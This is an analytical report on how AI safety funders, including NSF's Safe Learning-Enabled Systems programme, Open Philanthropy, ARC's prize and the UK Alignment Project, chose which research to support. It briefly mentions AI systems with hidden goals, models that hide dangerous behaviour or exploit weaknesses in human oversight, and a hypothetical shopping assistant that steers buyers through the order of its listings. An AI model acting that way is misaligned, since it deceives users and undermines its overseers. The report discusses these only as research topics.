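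Eleven projects are too few to show that reviewers disfavored proposals about hidden goals. If one in ten eligible proposals was about hidden goals and reviewers judged all proposals on equal terms, the chance of getting none among 11 winners would be 0.9¹¹, or 31%. If the share was one in five, the chance would be 9%, and the empty row would begin to suggest bias. NSF knows the true share but keeps rejected proposals confidential.

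One of the Pennsylvania projects gives an example of a checkable safety problem. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes Nikolai Matni and George Pappas's plan to send a four-legged robot on a simulated search-and-rescue mission over unpredictable ground. They would first train the robot on the problems they could foresee. During the mission, the robot would try to recognise situations outside its training and balance staying safe against learning more about them. The researchers would then use the new data in the next round of training.

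They also want a theory of which data matter most for safety. A robot learns little about slipping from hours of walking on flat ground, but a lot from one step on a patch of oil. Matni told Mallon that he was "okay with losing a few robots." The approach depends on failures that the researchers can see and learn from, whereas Wentworth's Carol had turned away from her problem because some of its failures would be undetectable.

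This work is useful and ambitious, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a learning robot will cope with ground it has never encountered. The problem is tractable only in the sense that the team can measure the result of each attempt.

### The second round

NSF made more awards in 2024. The ones below aren't a complete list, but they look much like the first group.

The University of New Hampshire received about $1.5 million for robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people live at home safely. Another award, described in CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, pays a team to search simulated traffic for situations that make a self-driving vehicle crash, then trace each crash to the part of the software that caused it and repair that part.

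A third award went to researchers who combine control theory with machine learning. One of them, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, received a $400,000 share, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The award's abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, uses the call's phrase "anomalous and unsafe behavior" four times and repeats most of the call's sentence about fixed test sets. The overlap strongly suggests that a call's wording shapes at least how applicants describe their work. It may not have changed the research itself, since applicants always echo the funder's language and the underlying project may have existed for years.

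The fourth award gave Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois $800,000 to develop safety measures that a computer can calculate from a language model's answers (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). Existing measures often depend on human labels, which take time to produce and vary from person to person. One aim is to detect inconsistency using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures how much of one distribution has to move to turn it into another.

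In a simple version of the idea, a tester asks a model whether a drug is safe, using two different wordings. The model answers "yes" 80% of the time to the first wording and 50% of the time to the second. Moving 30 percentage points from "yes" to "no" in the first distribution makes it match the second, so the inconsistency is 0.3. A model that always answered "yes" would score a perfect 0, even if the drug were dangerous. Zhao and Zhang also plan to compare answers with documents from the internet, which should catch some such errors. That comparison wouldn't catch the shopping assistant from the first section if its answers were accurate and it steered buyers only through the order in which it listed sellers.

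An automatic score also makes it easier to publish within a three-year grant, and the Illinois team was already thinking about renewal. Before the work had properly begun, the two professors told Adams that they planned to ask NSF for further support when the grant ended. This doesn't show that the prospect of renewal influenced their choice of problem.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived, and NSF limited each researcher to two awards over its life. Three-year projects from the first round finish around the end of 2026. Their leaders will have to compete for general computer science money, where NSF usually asks for the results of earlier awards. If metrics influence these teams, the effect should be clearer in their next proposals than in their 2023 ones.

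### Bridges, aeroplanes and the people who study them

Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that the programme would apply lessons from building bridges and aeroplanes to software. He described the difficulty of keeping software safe while it continues to adapt to new data.

Engineers make bridges safe by calculating the loads, adding a margin and inspecting for cracks. This works for bridges because they fail when conditions change and behave the same whether or not anyone is inspecting them. It doesn't suit a system that behaves well whenever an inspector is present. A funder that thinks of AI as a new kind of bridge will reasonably pay for stress tests and monitors, whatever its view of publication lists.

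The applicants shared this view because many of them came from engineering. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop for the programme's researchers, held in Philadelphia in February 2025. Most of these researchers came from control theory, formal methods (using mathematical proof to check software) or the study of computer-controlled machines. The organisers thought this was too narrow, so they also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing.

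The NSF call gave a control theorist who had spent 15 years on keeping aircraft stable a chance to apply existing skills to AI. The programme probably added people to safety research instead of moving them from one part of it to another. The critics' third step, in which work shifts towards quick results, hardly applies to these newcomers, because they didn't move into robustness to get a grant renewed. The critics would have to argue instead that NSF recruited from the wrong departments.

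The workshop's list of future problems stayed close to these origins. Its representative questions concern how to define safety in each setting, measure uncertainty, monitor and certify systems, and defend language models against attack. None concerns hidden goals or the supervision of systems more capable than people. Although NSF had warned against relying on fixed tests, the NSF-funded participants also wanted new benchmarks and competitions so that researchers from different fields could share problems more easily.

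Alur and colleagues say that many robustness methods deal with narrow and artificial threats, a complaint similar to one Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018. They also say that formal verification has trouble with large systems and with properties, such as harm, that have no formula, and that a monitor watching a system in use usually has no correct answer to check against. Researchers trying to detect hidden goals face the last two problems too.

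Some grantees make verification easier by changing the system being verified. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025), a set of progress slides for the programme, lists learning models designed to be easier to verify, including compressed neural networks and small networks joined by transitions. This approach is sensible for a drone, whose designer can choose a smaller network, but it helps less with a very large chatbot that a company has already trained.

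NSF put more than $800 million into AI in fiscal year 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The first round of safety awards was worth about 1.4% of that. Someone who wants more money for research on hidden goals might do better to argue for a larger safety budget than to seek a share of the money for robotics research.

### Two thirds for evaluations

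Open Philanthropy's own grants are a better test of the critics' claim, because the foundation worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and doesn't have to follow NSF's rules. In late 2024, an outside count of its public database found $28 million in technical AI safety grants for that year, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, theory and everything else. Spending on work other than evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

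The count took a few hours and relied mostly on grant names, so some grants are probably in the wrong category. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy also replied that the comparison with 2022 and 2023 was unfair, because the year had two months left and some approved grants weren't yet on the website.

Grants missing from the website would more easily change the finding about evaluations' share than the finding about the fall since 2022. Evaluations accounted for about $19 million, so another $10 million in other grants would have brought their share down to half. If $9 million was what remained after an 80% drop, the 2022 figure was about $45 million, and about $36 million in grants would have to be missing to cancel the fall. The drop was probably smaller than 80%, but late paperwork is unlikely to explain all of it.

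Metrics are still a poor explanation for the evaluation grants. Most of these grants came from a single call in which Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks of what language models can do. That call would have led to benchmark grants even if nobody on the foundation's staff had ever looked at a citation count.

The same grantmaker also wanted evaluations because, it argued, they can show people what a model can do and how fast that is changing, which may persuade companies and governments to put effort into safeguards. The person who made the count worried that the field would understand very well when dangerous systems arrive but have no way to stop them. Both views are guesses about how people will react to a warning. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is some evidence for the grantmaker's view, though those tests measured the model's behaviour as well as its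 abilities.

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the foundation, wrote that its grantmaking had also been "too bottlenecked" by the difficulty of hiring people who could judge such work. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund.

A shortage of expert staff could lead funders to favour benchmarks even if they don't think benchmarks are better. One grantmaker can put out a single call for benchmarks and quickly compare dozens of similar proposals, but may need a week to understand an unusual theoretical project. Publication lists also save time, so a funder that gives up metrics without hiring more experts may find another shortcut.

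NSF, by contrast, expected to make about nine awards in the first round and made 11, and Littman spoke of "some really fantastic proposals". Unlike alignment research, control theory has had decades to train people who know how to write a proposal. The two funders may also have judged proposals by different standards, since NSF wanted rigorous guarantees and Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce catastrophic risk.

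Some researchers object that the foundation funds so much of the field that other donors assume technical work is taken care of, while theory gets little. One of them had recently met two people who burned out doing work they didn't believe in because that was where the jobs were. Two cases are weak evidence, but the complaint describes how a funder could steer a field through its preferences alone, even if metrics were abolished.

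Open Philanthropy's next large call was broader, offering roughly $40 million in early 2025 for research in 21 areas of technical safety. The areas included whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, how models might exploit weaknesses in human oversight, and new "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. Applicants began with an outline of up to 300 words, so the first step took little time and didn't depend on a long track record.

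The foundation had therefore asked for benchmarks in one call and for work on hidden goals in a later one, without changing how it treated publication lists. This suggests that its priorities and the wording of its calls were the main influence on its portfolio. But planted-goal models had by then made part of the problem tractable, so the foundation may have become more interested in hidden goals partly because the work was easier to check. A call also shows only what a funder hoped to fund. Sorting Coefficient Giving's 2025 and 2026 awards into the categories of the 2024 count would show how much of the money reached the harder areas.

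### Counting papers instead of grants

Counts of published research cover more people, but they are less direct evidence of what funders paid for. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review dealt with noise and outliers, which resembles NSF's portfolio. Some of these papers' authors had grants, but others worked at companies or were students with neither a grant nor a company job, so the resemblance can't show that grants led to this focus.

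The result also depends on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh and estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. In a count about 80 times as large, the share of papers on hidden goals could look tiny even if the number of people working on the topic had grown quickly.

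### Prizes, proofs and the Alignment Project

A few funders have paid for work on hard problems without judging it by publications or benchmark scores. The cheapest attempt was a prize that the Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond in the vault. Anyone could propose a method, and the judges looked for cases where it would fail. They could reward a proposal that overcame the known objections even if they then thought of a new one.

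The contest drew 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and gave another 24 entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. That is about a third of the maximum budget for one of NSF's smaller projects. More than a quarter of the entrants received money, though none had solved the problem. For its money, the center got a set of strategies, the reasons each could fail, and the names of people who were good at thinking about the subject.

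The judges paid for informative failures, which is close to the approach Manso's model supports. This worked because they understood the problem well enough to tell a new failure from an old one, which a general panel couldn't have done. Prizes are paid after the work is done, so they suit an idea that someone can develop over a few weekends but don't help a person who needs a salary for four years.

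Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds longer-term research. Its researchers want an AI system to provide a proof that its plan is safe, and a simpler program to check that proof. The proof would rest on a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and on a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. If this works, people could rely on a system without understanding how it reached its plan, as long as the model and the statement were right.

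The agency gives its programme directors wide freedom to choose projects and move money between them, so publication metrics have much less formal weight than in an ordinary panel. Yet the work overlaps a good deal with what NSF funded. Both funders wanted guarantees backed by proof, and both drew on people who verify software. Their rules are so different that they are unlikely to explain the overlap. A simpler explanation is that the funders shared a belief about what would make AI safe.

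The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project goes furthest towards funding the subjects that critics say funders neglect. It has £27 million and supports about 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 each. They cover interpretability, the control of untrustworthy systems, complexity theory, game theory and the design of oversight methods. The institute employs researchers who work on these problems, including some who have published on debate, so it can judge a project that has no papers yet by having one of them read the project's notes.

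The institute made its first awards in early 2026, so it is too early to learn much from the results. Its decisions about which teams to fund again will be more revealing. If it keeps supporting theorists who produce only a well-explained dead end, it will have done something few public funders attempt. But if the second group of projects contains noticeably more experiments than the first, the critics will have a clearer example than any in NSF's portfolio, because the institute set out to fund the hard problems.

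### Telling metrics apart from other causes

The funders with the fewest formal metrics haven't consistently chosen the hardest problems. Open Philanthropy spent most of its 2024 money on evaluations, while the Alignment Project, which is publicly funded, supports theory. If publication metrics were the main influence on these choices, the pattern should be closer to the reverse. This evidence is rough because applicants to all these funders may still need papers to get a job.

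NSF could use its existing records to sort all the proposals to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems by problem, including the ones it rejected, and publish only the totals. If 15% of the proposals were about hidden goals or oversight and none of them won, the reviewers' choices would be the likely reason. If almost nobody proposed such work, the cause would be the wording of the call or the supply of applicants.

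The applicants' earlier papers would help show whether the call changed what they worked on. Those who had studied hidden goals but proposed robot research to NSF were probably responding to the call, while those who had always worked on robots didn't have to change topics.

Neither exercise isolates metrics. For that, a funder would have to vary its rules on purpose. It could write two versions of a call, one listing robustness and monitoring and the other open to any safety problem. It could also write two renewal rules, one asking for accepted papers and the other asking for a frank account of what the team had learned. Researchers would receive one of the four combinations at random. With invented results, the share of proposals on hidden goals or oversight might look like this:

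| | Renewal depends on papers | Renewal depends on an account of what was learned |
|---|---|---|
| Call lists robustness and monitoring | 2% | 3% |
| Call is open to any safety problem | 15% | 25% |

In this example, the renewal rule matters a good deal, but only when the call allows hard problems. Under the narrow call, in the top row, changing the rule adds one percentage point, so someone who saw only that row would conclude that metrics are harmless. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems falls mostly in that row, so its awards can't show whether metrics do harm.

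To reliably detect a difference between 15% and 25%, the experiment would need about 250 proposals for each version of the open call. The 2022 prize attracted 197 in total, so several funders would have to take part. They would also have to keep their promise about renewals, because researchers who suspected that a panel would count their papers anyway would keep choosing problems that lead to papers.
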